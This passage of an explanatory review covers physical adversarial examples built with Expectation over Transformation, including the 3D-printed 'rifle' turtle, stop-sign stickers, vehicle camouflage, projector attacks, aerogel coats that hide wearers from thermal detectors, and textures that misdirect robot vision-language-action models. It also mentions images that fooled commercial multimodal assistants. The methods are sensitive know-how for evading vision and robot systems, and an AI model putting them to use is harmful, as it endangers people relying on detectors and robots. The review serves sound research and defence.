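Something similar happens in real networks. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) wanted perturbations that tolerate shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction, which requires averaging gradients from 441 shifted copies of the image. As in the example, each gradient must be shifted back before averaging. If the network responds almost identically to slightly shifted images, the 441 gradients are nearly the same before they are shifted back, so the attacker can compute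 one gradient and average shifted copies of it. This blurs the gradient, removing fine detail. Dong and colleagues aimed to fool models whose weights they didn't have, not cameras. Xiang and colleagues extended the shortcut to rotation and scaling by using polar coordinates, where both become shifts. Their perturbations had circular patterns and were smoother than those of the attack they started from.

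If the weights are instead $(1,-1,1,-1)$, the shifted gradient is $(-1,1,-1,1)$ and the average is zero. Any perturbation that helps the attacker in one view hurts equally in the other, so a larger budget makes no difference. For this model, the distribution of transformations is too large for one perturbation to work across it. Athalye and colleagues give a more extreme case, a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which erases both the perturbation and the cat.

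Between these extremes, a wider distribution generally requires a larger perturbation. By their account, surviving rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller perturbation than surviving rotation, shifts and rescaling together. A wider distribution also makes the optimisation harder. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) includes only effects with a justified range, such as tilts of up to 35 degrees for a roadside sign, because overly complex transformations kept the optimisation from converging on a good solution.

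### A thousand images, a thousand views each

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT on flat images. They took the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, picked a random target class for each, and computed one perturbation per image against Inception v3. They chose the transformations to approximate what happens when someone prints a picture and photographs it, and drew each setting evenly from its range:

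| Transformation | Range |
|---|---|
| Scale | 0.9 to 1.4 times the original size |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° |
| Lightening or darkening | −0.05 to 0.05 (about 13 levels out of 255 either way) |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 (up to about 26 levels) |
| Shift | any that keeps the image in bounds |

They then classified every image under 1,000 random transformations. Across a million views of the perturbed images, the classifier chose the target class 96.4% of the time, and even the least successful image produced its target in 80.1% of views. The classifier labelled the original images correctly in 70.0% of transformed views, but the perturbed ones in only 0.9%, which is about a quarter of the views that missed the target.

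Some of the missing 30% on the originals is unrelated to any attack. In one sample, the classifier gave "speedboat" a probability of only 14% in one view of an unperturbed speedboat and 1% in three others. In another sample, a tiger cat perturbed to be classified as a tiger, the attack succeeded only partly. The probability of "tiger" across four views was 54%, 84%, 22% and 79%, and in the third view the classifier favoured "tiger cat" at 59%.

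The visibility of the changes is harder to judge. Athalye and colleagues describe many of them as imperceptible and others as noticeable. They report a mean $\ell_2$ distance of $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$, but the captions of their sample images give values around 0.2, presumably on a different scale. Neither figure converts easily into the levels out of 255 used for other attacks, so we can't tell from this experiment how much larger the changes had to be to make them robust.

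The noise in this test can be three times as large as a common perturbation budget of 8 levels, but it barely weakens the attack because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. In a linear model with weights of similar size, a pattern of 8 levels on a 300-by-300 picture moves the score about 160 times as far as typical noise of 26 levels. Uniform brightening doesn't weaken the attack either, because it adds the same amount to the score with or without the perturbation. Rotation, scaling and shifts are harder to survive because they misalign the pattern, as cropping does.

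In tests by Xiang and colleagues, EOT did worse than plain PGD at the original angle but better at the others, as with the four pixels. With a budget of 16 levels and any wrong answer counting as success, PGD fooled Inception v3 on 100% of images at the original angle, but on only 57% at a rotation of 30 degrees in one direction and 60% in the other. EOT succeeded on 82% at every angle they tried, including the original. EOT can probably do better than this, because Xiang and colleagues ran it as a baseline for their own attack, with 50 steps and a wide distribution of transformations that included halving the image's size. Their attack averaged 94% across the transformations they tested, compared with 78% for EOT, and took about a hundredth of the time.

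### Views that the attacker did not plan for

EOT offers no guarantee for views outside $T$. An attacker who optimised for rotations of up to 22.5 degrees may still succeed at 40 degrees, but the objective doesn't cover that angle. Athalye and colleagues suggest that anyone who needs more certainty should model the real conditions more precisely.

That can be difficult even for something as simple as coloured light. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) tested a patch, a printed pattern meant to stop the detector YOLO from finding objects, and changed the hue of the scene either by editing the image or by switching on a coloured lamp. On a scale where 1 means perfect detection, YOLO scored 0.14 on the edited images and 0.4 under the lamp, so the patch was much weaker in real light than the simulation had suggested. An attacker whose $T$ contained only digital hue changes would have optimised the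 patch for conditions that don't match real coloured light.

Adding the right kind of transformation doesn't always help either. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports patches that worked digitally but failed once printed and photographed from above. The researchers suspected that the large changes of scale between the file, the print and the aerial picture were the cause, but including average scale changes when optimising some patches did not improve the results. Either scale was not the main problem or they had not modelled it well enough.

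A perturbation can also fail under some transformations in $T$, because a high average gain doesn't require a gain in every view. In the example of four pixels with weights $(3,-1,3,-1)$, if the camera shifts the image only one time in five, the striped change $\epsilon(1,-1,1,-1)$ gains $8\epsilon$ in four views out of five and loses $8\epsilon$ in the fifth, an average gain of $4.8\epsilon$. Brightening all four pixels by $\epsilon$ gains $4\epsilon$ every time, so the stripes have the higher average even though they fail in 20% of views. The logarithm in the real objective penalises such failures more heavily but doesn't rule them out.

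Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, looked for weak spots of this kind in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Using an extended version of EOT, they produced 24 ranges of rotation, scaling and shearing within which the digits fooled the network at least 90% of the time, and 95.5% on average. They then sampled only the corner of each range nearest to the original image, a tenth as wide as the range in each direction. In 14 of the 24 corners the success rate was below 50%, and in nine it was zero. Because three settings vary, each corner is a thousandth of its range and hardly affects the average. The corner matters if real views cluster there, as they might near an untransformed image. Dimitrov and colleagues can prove that some ranges have no weak spots, but the proofs don't yet scale to ImageNet-sized networks.

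Another remedy is to optimise for the worst views instead of the average. Wang and colleagues weight each kind of transformation and increase the weights of those on which the attack is doing badly. They report average improvements of 9% to 35% over PGD on small images across three uses of this idea, one of which is robustness to transformations. In the four-pixel example, a worst-case attacker brightens all four pixels no matter how rarely the camera shifts. Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, worked with 3D scans instead of photographs and found that objects optimised with EOT still failed under some transformations. Their alternative searches for a varied set of the transformations that most harm the attack and optimises against those, which raised the success rate. The search adds a second optimisation inside the first and covers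 only the transformations the attacker thought to include.

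## How was the 3D-printed turtle made, and how well did it work?

The students who made the turtle did not believe that seeing an object from many angles would cancel out an attack. "We thought, there's no way that's true!" Andrew Ilyas recalled in *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?*, a profile by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. The students had no professor as a co-author and published as "Lab 6", after their department's number. They first showed the turtle at the end of October 2017, three and a half months after the printed kitten.

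Unlike the kitten image, a toy turtle shows the camera only half its pattern at a time, and rotating or rescaling a flat image doesn't reproduce how the view changes when someone turns the turtle. Athalye and colleagues therefore put a 3D renderer, software that draws an object from its shape and colours, inside the EOT loop.

### Getting gradients through a renderer

The attacker changes only the turtle's texture $x$, a flat image that the software wraps around the turtle's shape. For each sampled pose, the renderer produces a picture of the textured turtle, and the classifier labels it. To improve the texture, the attacker needs to know how changing each pixel affects the loss.

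Ordinary renderers don't supply this information, and as the turtle turns, a flipper can suddenly cover part of the shell. But the attacker doesn't need to know how the picture changes with the pose. Once the pose is fixed, the part of the texture that shows up at each pixel no longer depends on the colours. Every pixel is either a weighted blend of a few texture dots or a piece of background, so the whole rendering is linear in the texture:

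$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

The matrix $M$, which Athalye and colleagues call the coordinate map, holds the blending weights, and $b$ holds the background. Standard renderers compute which texture point belongs at each screen point. The group modified one to return these coordinates, built $M$ from them, and differentiated through $Mx + b$ instead of the renderer.

Suppose a texture has four dots and the picture has three pixels. In one pose, pixel 1 shows dot 1, pixel 2 falls halfway between dots 1 and 2, and pixel 3 shows a light background. Dots 3 and 4 are on the far side of the object:

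$$t(x) = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\ 0.5&0.5&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\\x_3\\x_4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Backpropagation through the classifier gives the gradient of the loss for the three pixels, say $(2, -4, 1)$. Multiplying it by the transpose of $M$ gives the gradient for the four dots, $(0, -2, 0, 0)$. Brightening dot 2 therefore lowers the loss. Dot 1 appears in two pixels, where its effects cancel, so a small change to it doesn't affect the loss. Dots 3 and 4 are out of sight, and the attacker can't use pixel 3.

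A single pose gives no information about the hidden side of the object, so the attacker has to average over many. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 poses per step. Computing a new $M$ and $b$ for every new pose is slow, so they reused up to 80% of each batch in the next one, leaving at least 8 new poses per step. This cuts the rendering to as little as a fifth. A run of 100 steps would still use at least 832 different poses, which makes it hard to end up with a texture that works from only a few favourable ones.

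The formula describes only simple rendering. For example, it leaves out light that bounces from one part of the object to another, because the reflected colour would depend on two parts of the texture multiplied together. *Transferable 3D Adversarial Textures using End-to-end Optimization* (Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) later used a renderer that is differentiable throughout.

### Two hundred simulated objects

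An attacker can test textures on a computer before printing anything at scale. Athalye and colleagues took ten 3D models from websites that distribute them: a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi. For each model, they made one texture for each of 20 randomly chosen target classes, 200 in all, and tested every texture in 100 random poses. The object could face any direction against a plain background of random colour. The classifier was again Inception v3, which classifies 78.0% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly.

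For each texture, they tried four values of $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty on visible change. They report keeping the smallest value that still gave more than 90% adversariality on 100 poses held out from the optimisation. They probably meant "largest", since a smaller $\lambda$ permits a more visible change.

On average, the classifier chose the correct class in only 1.1% of views of the 3D textures and the target class in 83.4%, compared with 96.4% for the flat images. The spread differed more than the average, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points across the 3D textures and 4.4 across the flat images. Most of the spread in the 3D results came from a long tail of textures that did badly. In an earlier version of the experiment, with five models and 100 textures, the average was 84.0% and at least one texture never produced its target.

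Sample views from Athalye and colleagues' earlier version show how uneven the results were. The figures are the probabilities that the classifier gave to the target class in four random poses:

| Object | Target class | Probability of the target in four poses |
|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Jigsaw puzzle | 100%, 99%, 99%, 83% |
| Turtle | Bouvier des Flandres (a dog) | 1%, 6%, 21%, 84% |
| Dog | Bittern (a bird) | 97%, 91%, 98%, 97% |
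| Barrel | Guillotine | 10%, 95%, 91%, 4% |
| Baseball | Airedale (a dog) | 94%, 6%, 96%, 18% |

It was easy to make the classifier label the turtle a jigsaw puzzle but hard to make it label the same turtle a Bouvier, so the choice of target can matter as much as the object. When a texture missed its target, the classifier rarely chose the correct class instead. In the poses where the Airedale and Bouvier textures missed, it gave the correct class a probability of 1% or less.

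Some of the errors would have happened without the attack. Inception v3 labelled the unperturbed models correctly in only 68.8% of views, because a random rotation often shows a car from below or a sofa from behind. Alcorn (2019), in *Strike With a Pose*, found that ImageNet classifiers correctly label only 3.09% of the possible positions and rotations of a 3D object, though that figure covers a much wider range of positions than this experiment, which kept the object near the centre of the frame at an almost constant distance. A wrong answer alone is therefore weak evidence of a successful attack on a 3D object. An answer that matches the target class is better evidence, since the classifier gave that answer for the unperturbed models in just 0.01% of views.

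### A wide range of bad colours

For the printed objects, Athalye and colleagues chose a turtle and a baseball, and picked the targets at random: "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. They couldn't write down the true distribution of views in a real room, so they used a crude stand-in and hoped that success would carry over. It added light, camera noise and printing errors to the random poses, and drew each setting evenly from its range, except that the noise itself was Gaussian:

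| Setting | Range | Stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0 | viewpoint |
| Sideways and vertical shift | −0.05 to 0.05 | viewpoint |
| Rotation | any | viewpoint |
| Background, each colour channel | 0.1 to 1.0 | surroundings |
| Amount added to all channels | −0.15 to 0.15 | lighting |
| Factor multiplying all channels | 0.5 to 2.0 | lighting |
| Amount added to each channel separately | −0.15 to 0.15 | printing error |
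| Factor multiplying each channel separately | 0.7 to 1.3 | printing error |
| Noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 | camera |

The paper gives no units for distance, but only the ratio between distances matters, and it is small. An object at 3.0 looks about 17% smaller than the same object at 2.5. The colour ranges are much wider. If the scaling comes before the addition, the simulated printer can turn a dot with a red value of 0.5 into anything from 0.20 to 0.80, and the simulated lamp can then halve or double the result. For the flat images, the only colour change apart from noise had been a shift in brightness of up to 0.05.

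All these colour changes multiply pixel values or add to them, so the picture remains a linear function of the texture and gradients can still be computed.

To correct for printer errors in their eyeglass frames, Sharif and colleagues had measured how their printer reproduced colours and built a colour map. Such a map works only if the printer makes the same error every time. Athalye and colleagues used commercial colour 3D printing, and its accuracy varied from one print to the next. They therefore treated the error as one more random transformation and looked for a texture that would survive any printing error within the ranges above.

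Allowing for colour errors in printing requires a larger perturbation than any single print would need. Athalye and colleagues expected that a more accurate printer, or a model of the colours the printer can produce, would have let them make smaller changes. The errors were large. A sheet from an ordinary laser printer looked noticeably different from the 3D print of the same texture, and neither matched the digital file.

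### A hundred photographs of each

The group printed the two objects and took 100 photographs of each from a variety of viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled them as follows:

| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% (rifle) | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% (espresso) | 31% | 10% |

According to the paper's text, the classifier recognised the unperturbed prints in every photograph, though one caption gives "nearly 100%" for the turtle. If Inception v3 had also often misclassified an ordinary plastic turtle, the 98% error rate would be little evidence that the perturbation worked.

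The majority vote that Lu and colleagues had suggested would not have helped against these objects. Over all 100 photographs, "rifle" would get 82 votes to 2 for all kinds of turtle combined, and "espresso" would get 59 to 10 for "baseball".

When the attack missed its target class, the classifier often chose a related one. After "rifle", the most common answers for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", in that order. The classifier often took the baseball for coffee or a bakery. For a system that looks for weapons, a revolver is as much of a false alarm as a rifle, so 82% understates how often this turtle would set it off. The near misses also suggest that the texture had general features of guns, as the classifier represents them, rather than a fragile pattern that happened to favour one class, but nobody tested that directly.

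The simulated backgrounds used to optimise the texture were all plain colours, but labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) shows photographs that fooled the classifier in front of backgrounds that should have helped it, such as an underwater scene for the turtle and a baseball mitt for the ball. These were chosen examples, reported without a success rate. The paper adds three pictures of the turtle under very different lighting, all of which the classifier labelled "rifle".

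As with the flat images, some of the changes are noticeable, though Athalye and colleagues say the original object is always identifiable. They also say 3D objects generally need larger changes than flat images, but it is unclear from their measurements how much larger. The published paper gives an average distance of $5.9 \times 10^{-3}$ for the simulated 3D objects, roughly 100 times the figure for flat images, whereas the earlier version gave $6.5 \times 10^{-5}$, almost the same as for flat images. Between the two versions, the group switched from measuring in red, green and blue to measuring in LAB, but the flat-image figure did not change, so it may be left over from the old scale.

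### Not from every angle

The turtle is often described as being classified as a rifle from any direction, a description that began with its makers. A caption in their paper says that they perturbed the turtle to classify as a rifle "at every viewpoint". The post by labsix makes the same claim about the finished turtle, and also claims that the baseball is classified as an espresso "at every angle". *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, MIT CSAIL's announcement, repeats the claim for both objects.

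The group's own photographs contradict this, since the classifier gave an answer other than the intended one in 18 of 100 pictures of the turtle and 41 of 100 pictures of the baseball. The optimisation aimed for "every viewpoint" by sampling rotations in all directions, but it did not achieve this. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* more accurately says that the turtle is misclassified as a rifle "in most of the cases".

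The 82% is less exact than it looks. Even if the photographs were a random sample of views, the margin of error would put the true rate between 73% and 88% for the turtle and between 49% and 68% for the baseball. Athalye and colleagues don't call the viewpoints random, because the photographer walked around the objects and moved the camera up and down. A person walking around a table sees the sides of a turtle much more often than its belly, and a different route could give a higher or lower figure. The choice of viewpoints may also partly explain why the classifier did so much better on the unperturbed prints than on the simulated models, although turtles and baseballs may simply be easier to recognise than most of the other objects.

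The announcement from MIT CSAIL also said that the team could make a classifier see an object "as anything they want", and that the method could produce a bomb that a classifier would label a tomato. The tail of failed textures in the simulation makes "anything" too strong. The same announcement was more careful about practical use. It said there was no evidence that anyone was doing this, that 3D printing was tedious and expensive, and that airport scanners use X-rays, which would make a disguised bomb very hard to pull off. (The paper, by contrast, calls the printing technology "low-cost".)

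The attacker also had every advantage except control of the camera. Athalye and colleagues knew which network would classify the turtle, had its weights, and tested the photographs on it. Two months later, the group, labsix, acknowledged in *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017) that attackers of deployed systems rarely have such access. The turtle therefore shows that a printed object can make a network give one chosen wrong answer across most changes of angle and light, at least when the attacker knows the network completely.

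### The turtle in front of other networks

One outsider did test the physical turtle. Prabhant Singh, of the University of Tartu, photographed it at the NIPS machine-learning conference for a challenge that invited people to reproduce papers submitted to the 2018 ICLR conference. He had already reproduced the method on flat images. He then gave three photographs of the turtle to six networks trained on ImageNet, and reported one of them in detail:

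| Network | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Pencil sharpener | 67.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Comic book | 100% |
| Xception | Table lamp | 84.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Bucket | 20% |
| VGG19 | Mask | 10.9% |
| VGG16 | Turtle | 3.6% |

None of the networks classified the turtle as a rifle, and only one classified it as a turtle, with very low confidence. Singh concluded that the turtle was robust because nearly every network got it wrong. That conclusion is generous to the attack, since he photographed no unperturbed turtle for comparison and notes that his pictures fell outside the range of camera distances in the paper. Inception-ResNet v2 also gave the label "comic book" with 100% confidence when he tested it on a perturbed cat, which looks more like a mistake in preparing the images than an effect of either attack. The result from Inception v3 is the most surprising, because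 the group had optimised the turtle for that architecture, but Singh used a copy from a different software library, and its weights may have been different. The test gives no evidence that the "rifle" label transfers to other networks, but it is too small to rule that out.

There appears to be no published test of the original turtle on current vision models. *Laundering AI Authority* reports that adversarial images made with standard attacks on public CLIP models, which match pictures with text, reliably fooled commercial systems including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. But those images were digital and targeted a much newer kind of model than the turtle did, so the result doesn't show how a current system would classify a plastic turtle whose colours were optimised for a single network in 2017.

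## What other objects and models has the method been shown to fool?

The turtle fooled one image classifier, and its makers had that classifier's weights. Researchers have since applied the same averaging over views to road signs, cars, clothing, projected light and objects that robots handle. They have also attacked object detectors and robot controllers. These attacks work much less well on models the researchers had no access to when making the pattern.

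### Stickers on a stop sign

In the same summer as the printed kitten, Eykholt and colleagues designed graffiti-like stickers to make a classifier of American road signs label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45". They confined the stickers to a few rectangles on the sign, where the colours could change a lot. They optimised them over photographs of stop signs from different distances and angles, plus some simulated variation.

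They also had to avoid colours that a printer can't produce. For this they used the non-printability score, which Sharif and colleagues had devised for their eyeglass frames. If $P$ is a set of colours that the printer can reproduce, the score of a colour $\hat p$ in the pattern is

$$\mathrm{NPS}(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat p - p|$$

and the attacker adds up the scores of all the colours used. A colour that matches any printable one makes one factor zero, so it costs nothing, while a colour far from all of them costs a lot. Adding the total to the loss pulls the pattern towards printable colours. The score doesn't help with errors that vary from one print to the next, which the turtle's makers handled by simulating random colour errors.

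The classifier gave the target label to every laboratory photograph of a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it, and to 84.8% of the tested video frames filmed from a moving car. But these pictures were cropped to the sign, and a car has to detect a sign before classifying it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reports that a standard object detector still found these signs reliably.

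### A patch beside the object

In December 2017, Brown, Mané and colleagues dropped the requirement that the change be small. Their *Adversarial Patch* is a printed picture that someone can put down next to an object. It combines EOT with a universal perturbation, because the attacker averages over images as well as transformations:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log f(A(p,x,l,t))_{y_{\text{target}}}\big]$$

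Here $A$ transforms the patch $p$ by $t$ and pastes it into image $x$ at location $l$. The formula contains no $\epsilon$, so the patch can look like anything within the limited area it covers. In one demonstration, a network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. With the patch on the table, the network classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence.

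This works partly because a classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, so the patch only has to influence that answer more than the banana does. A detector can report both a banana and a toaster in the same picture, so hiding an object from it is harder.

### Why detectors are harder to fool

Lu and colleagues tested two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO. Faster R-CNN first proposes boxes that might contain something, then classifies the contents of each. YOLO predicts boxes and labels together from a fixed grid. To hide a stop sign from either detector, an attacker has to lower the "stop sign" score in every box that covers it. The boxes fit the sign loosely and shift from frame to frame, and the network may resize their contents, which can disrupt a carefully aligned pattern. In YOLO, pixels outside a box can also influence its label.

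Their attack minimises

$$\Phi(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{b}\, \phi_s(b)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the pattern on the sign and $\phi_s(b)$ is the "stop sign" score of box $b$ in frame $i$. The average over frames plays the same role as in EOT, except that the frames come from a fixed set of videos. The maximum is there because one confident box is enough for the detector to find the sign.

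They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, and used 12 to make the patterns and the rest to check them. Hiding the sign in a single frame took only a tiny change. Every pattern that worked across frames visibly defaced the sign, even when they added a penalty for visible change. They made three such patterns, the third much more extreme than the others, and counted how often the detectors still found the sign:

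| Pattern | Added to video: Faster R-CNN | Added to video: YOLO | Printed: Faster R-CNN | Ordinary sign nearby: Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 110 | 85 of 110 | 121 of 185 | 109 of 187 |
| Second | 10 of 110 | 73 of 110 | 86 of 201 | 77 of 159 |
| Third | 1 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 78 of 209 | 151 of 205 |

The digital attack on Faster R-CNN was a clear success, because the detector had found the unaltered sign in every frame. The evidence that the patterns also fool YOLO is weaker. Lu and colleagues say the digital versions fooled it about half the time, but by their counts YOLO found the sign in 71% of frames, and they don't report how often it found the sign without a pattern.

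Printing removed most of the effect. Faster R-CNN found the first two printed signs about as often as an ordinary, smaller sign nearby, and only the third pattern clearly lowered the detection rate, from 74% to 37%. When the third sign stood against the sky, Faster R-CNN still found it in 48 of the 51 nearest frames, so a car driving up to it would probably have detected it eventually. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign, like the stickers that had fooled the classifier, occasionally hid a distant sign but never a near one.

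Lu and colleagues concluded that the box-prediction step acts as a natural defence. But a better attack method might still succeed, and the argument about stop signs that the three had made with David Forsyth in July has the same weakness. They themselves suspected that a better model of the viewing conditions would narrow the gap between digital and printed results.

### Paint for a whole car

To hide a car from every side, an attacker has to design a pattern for the entire body, which takes a 3D renderer. According to *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the first designers of vehicle camouflage could not get gradients through their renderers, so one group trained a neural network to imitate the renderer and another searched for patterns with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. Later groups used fully differentiable renderers, and some of them modelled weather and how light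 interacts with surfaces.

Most of this work takes place in simulated streets that don't look quite like real ones. Two newer techniques build the scene from photographs. A neural radiance field is a network that learns to predict the colour and density of every point in the scene. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as many small translucent blobs, and software adjusts their positions, shapes, opacities and colours until the rendered scene matches the photographs. Gaussian splatting renders faster and looks more realistic, and software can compute gradients that measure how changes to the blobs would change the picture.

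In its standard form, though, a blob's colour can depend on the camera's viewing direction. An attacker who optimises those colours can end up with a car that shows a different pattern to every camera, which no paint can do. Lou and colleagues therefore separate the surface's colour from the light falling on it, and optimise only the surface colour.

They also replace EOT's plain average with one that gives more weight to the worst conditions. Their method samples a condition more often the higher the attack's loss is there, with probability proportional to $e^{L}$ in their experiments. Suppose the loss is 1 in three conditions and 5 in a fourth. EOT gives the fourth condition a quarter of the weight, and this method gives it 95%. In simulation, this change lowered the average precision of six detectors from 0.097 to 0.068. (Average precision combines the share of objects found with the share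 of detections that are right, and 1 is perfect.)

The physical test used a 1:24 model car covered with printed stickers and photographed from all sides under strong, normal and low light. The camera was 20 to 50 centimetres away, which corresponds to about 5 to 12 metres from a full-size car. Over roughly 1,200 photographs for each pattern, the stickers reduced the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 from 0.913 to 0.284, while the best earlier camouflage lowered it to 0.328. The attack was weakest in low light, where average precision was 0.364. These results show that a physical object can fool a detector from many sides, at least when the attacker covers the whole object and has the detector's weights.

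### Robots with moving cameras

A camera on a robot's wrist sees the same object from many distances and angles within seconds. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, attacked a network that turns the pictures from such a camera directly into movements. The robot was supposed to reach for a can of soup, and they tried to make it reach for a patterned mustard bottle instead. To find out how much the bottle's shape mattered, they compared it with a flat patch optimised with the same software.

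Seen almost face-on, the patch diverted the robot in 73% of attempts and the bottle in 78%. These rates fell to 27% and 51% at 50 to 60 degrees, and to 11% and 34% beyond 70 degrees. A flat patch looks much narrower when the camera moves to one side, and optimising over more angles can't restore the detail lost from the image.

The order in which Lee and colleagues sampled the distances also mattered. Only coarse features are visible from far away, while fine detail matters up close. When they began with distant views and gradually moved closer, the attack diverted the robot in 80% of attempts. Sampling all distances evenly throughout gave 74%. Starting close gave 67%, because the later distant views blurred the detail that the attack had already produced.

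In four set-ups of 30 trials each, patterned cubes and cylinders diverted a real robot in 50% to 73% of trials, compared with 72% to 76% in simulation. The attack needs a specific target to work well. When the researchers only tried to disturb the robot's movements, the object soon slipped out of view and the robot usually recovered.

In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language-action models, which take camera pictures and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Because their simulator gives no gradients for objects' appearance, they drew the object again in a differentiable renderer, with the same pose and lighting, and pasted it into the simulator's picture. They also gave more weight to moments when the scene changes quickly, such as when the gripper closes. This raised the failure rate of the model OpenVLA from 82.1% with equal weights to 88.1%.

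OpenVLA fails at 24.1% of the tasks without an attack and at 31.1% when the object has a random noise texture. A newer model, $\pi_{0.5}$, is much more reliable without an attack, but the attack still raised its failure rate from 2.8% to 69.3%.

A flat patch did better than the textures when the camera stayed where the attacker expected it, causing failure in 100% of attempts. Its failure rate fell to 67.4% when the camera angle changed and to 63.4% when objects were rotated. The textures stayed between 80.8% and 88.1% under changes of camera angle, object rotation and position. In trials with a real robot arm and 3D-printed objects, the textures caused failure about 67% of the time. The patch caused failure 41% to 51% of the time, and a patch optimised with EOT 50% to 57%, so EOT recovered only part of the difference.

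### Projected light and insulated clothing

Han, Deng and Huang (2026) show in *VIPA* that an attacker can shine a faint pattern on an object with a projector instead of altering its surface. They photograph the scene from 18 viewpoints under several projected patterns, and use Gaussian splatting to learn how projected light will look from each side. Then they optimise one pattern over all 18 views and three classifiers.

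The classifiers gave a wrong answer 75% of the time when tested from 20 new viewpoints in each of five scenes. Two earlier methods, each designed for a single viewpoint, caused errors 57% and 58% of the time. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes caused by odd angles. The classifiers gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer only 32% of the time, and none of the methods could make them classify a teddy bear as sunscreen.

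A separate test in three other scenes isolates the effect of averaging over views:

| Viewpoints used to make the pattern | Any wrong answer | The chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 10% |
| 5 | 69% | 21% |
| 9 | 79% | 29% |
| 12 | 83% | 39% |
| 18 | 91% | 51% |

The attack has practical limits that painting the object avoids. If the object moves even slightly, the pattern no longer lines up with it, and dark surfaces absorb too much of the light.

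Thermal cameras record heat, so they don't pick up printed colours. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) sewed and taped 36 squares of aerogel, an insulating material, inside an ordinary-looking coat. Each square appears as a dark patch in the thermal image. The attacker can choose only the position and rotation of each square, so the optimisation adjusts three numbers per square instead of thousands of colours. It uses EOT to account for small shifts of the squares, changes in temperature and views from all around the wearer.

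The coat hid its wearer from the detector YOLOv9 in 80.1% of images indoors and 76.9% outdoors. A coat with 36 randomly placed squares did so in 26.5% and 23.0% of images, and an ordinary coat in 7.1% and 8.4%. Insulation alone therefore explains some of the effect, but the arrangement explains most of it. The attack weakened quickly beyond 8 metres, and its success rate fell from 81% to 61% when standing wearers crossed their arms over the pattern.

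### Blurring and compression barely help

Several of these groups also tried cleaning up the image before the model received it. Lu and colleagues halved the resolution of each frame and then enlarged it again. This undid every perturbation made for a single image, so the detector found all ten signs. For the patterns made across many frames, it raised detections only from 12 to 27 out of 260, and for the printed signs it made no clear difference.

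Zhu and colleagues found that smoothing the thermal images or using fewer grey levels lowered the coat's success rate in simulation by 4 to 6 percentage points from 86%. JPEG compression, added noise, blurring and coarser colours left the failure rate caused by the robot textures in *Tex3D* at about 87%.

These patterns survived the defence even though none of the attackers had prepared for it. This is probably because optimising over many views had already removed the fine detail that such filters destroy. Lu and colleagues suggest, without testing it directly, that tiny perturbations work by adding up many small numerical effects, which is fragile, whereas large patterns work because the network recognises something in them.

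Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the first part of this explanation in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*. They penalise sharp colour changes between neighbouring points of their car camouflage. Without this penalty, the attack's success on the detectors used to make the pattern fell from 77% to 64%, so the smoother pattern was more effective.

### Models the attacker has not seen

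In most of these experiments, the attacker optimised the pattern on the same model it was meant to fool. Liu and colleagues argue that differentiable rendering and EOT have largely dealt with changes in viewpoint and lighting, and that the main obstacle to practical attacks is now transfer to unknown models. Other groups' results are mostly consistent with this.

In *Tex3D*, textures made for OpenVLA still caused failure in 62% to 71% of attempts on a close relative of that model. On the less closely related $\pi_{0.5}$, they caused failure in 28% to 37% of attempts, about half the rate for textures made for $\pi_{0.5}$ itself. The patterned bottle's success rate fell less when the network changed. It diverted the robot in 79% of attempts with the original network and 57% to 71% with three other architectures, although those networks had learned the same task.

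The best car camouflage lost much more of its effect on detectors it was not made for. In simulation, it reduced the average precision of YOLOv3, the detector it was made for, from 0.525 to 0.023. Average precision fell less for two large, more recent detectors, from 0.899 to 0.742 for DINO and from 0.939 to 0.675 for GLIP. Both still found the car most of the time, although Lou and colleagues describe the result as compromising even the most advanced vision systems.

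The usual remedy extends the averaging from views to models. With $K$ models and a loss $L_k$ for each, the attacker minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L_k(t(x'))\big]$$

in the hope that a pattern that fools several models will also fool others. Zhu and colleagues made a second coat this way, using YOLOv9 and two other detectors. These are the physical success rates against some of the detectors that neither coat was made for:

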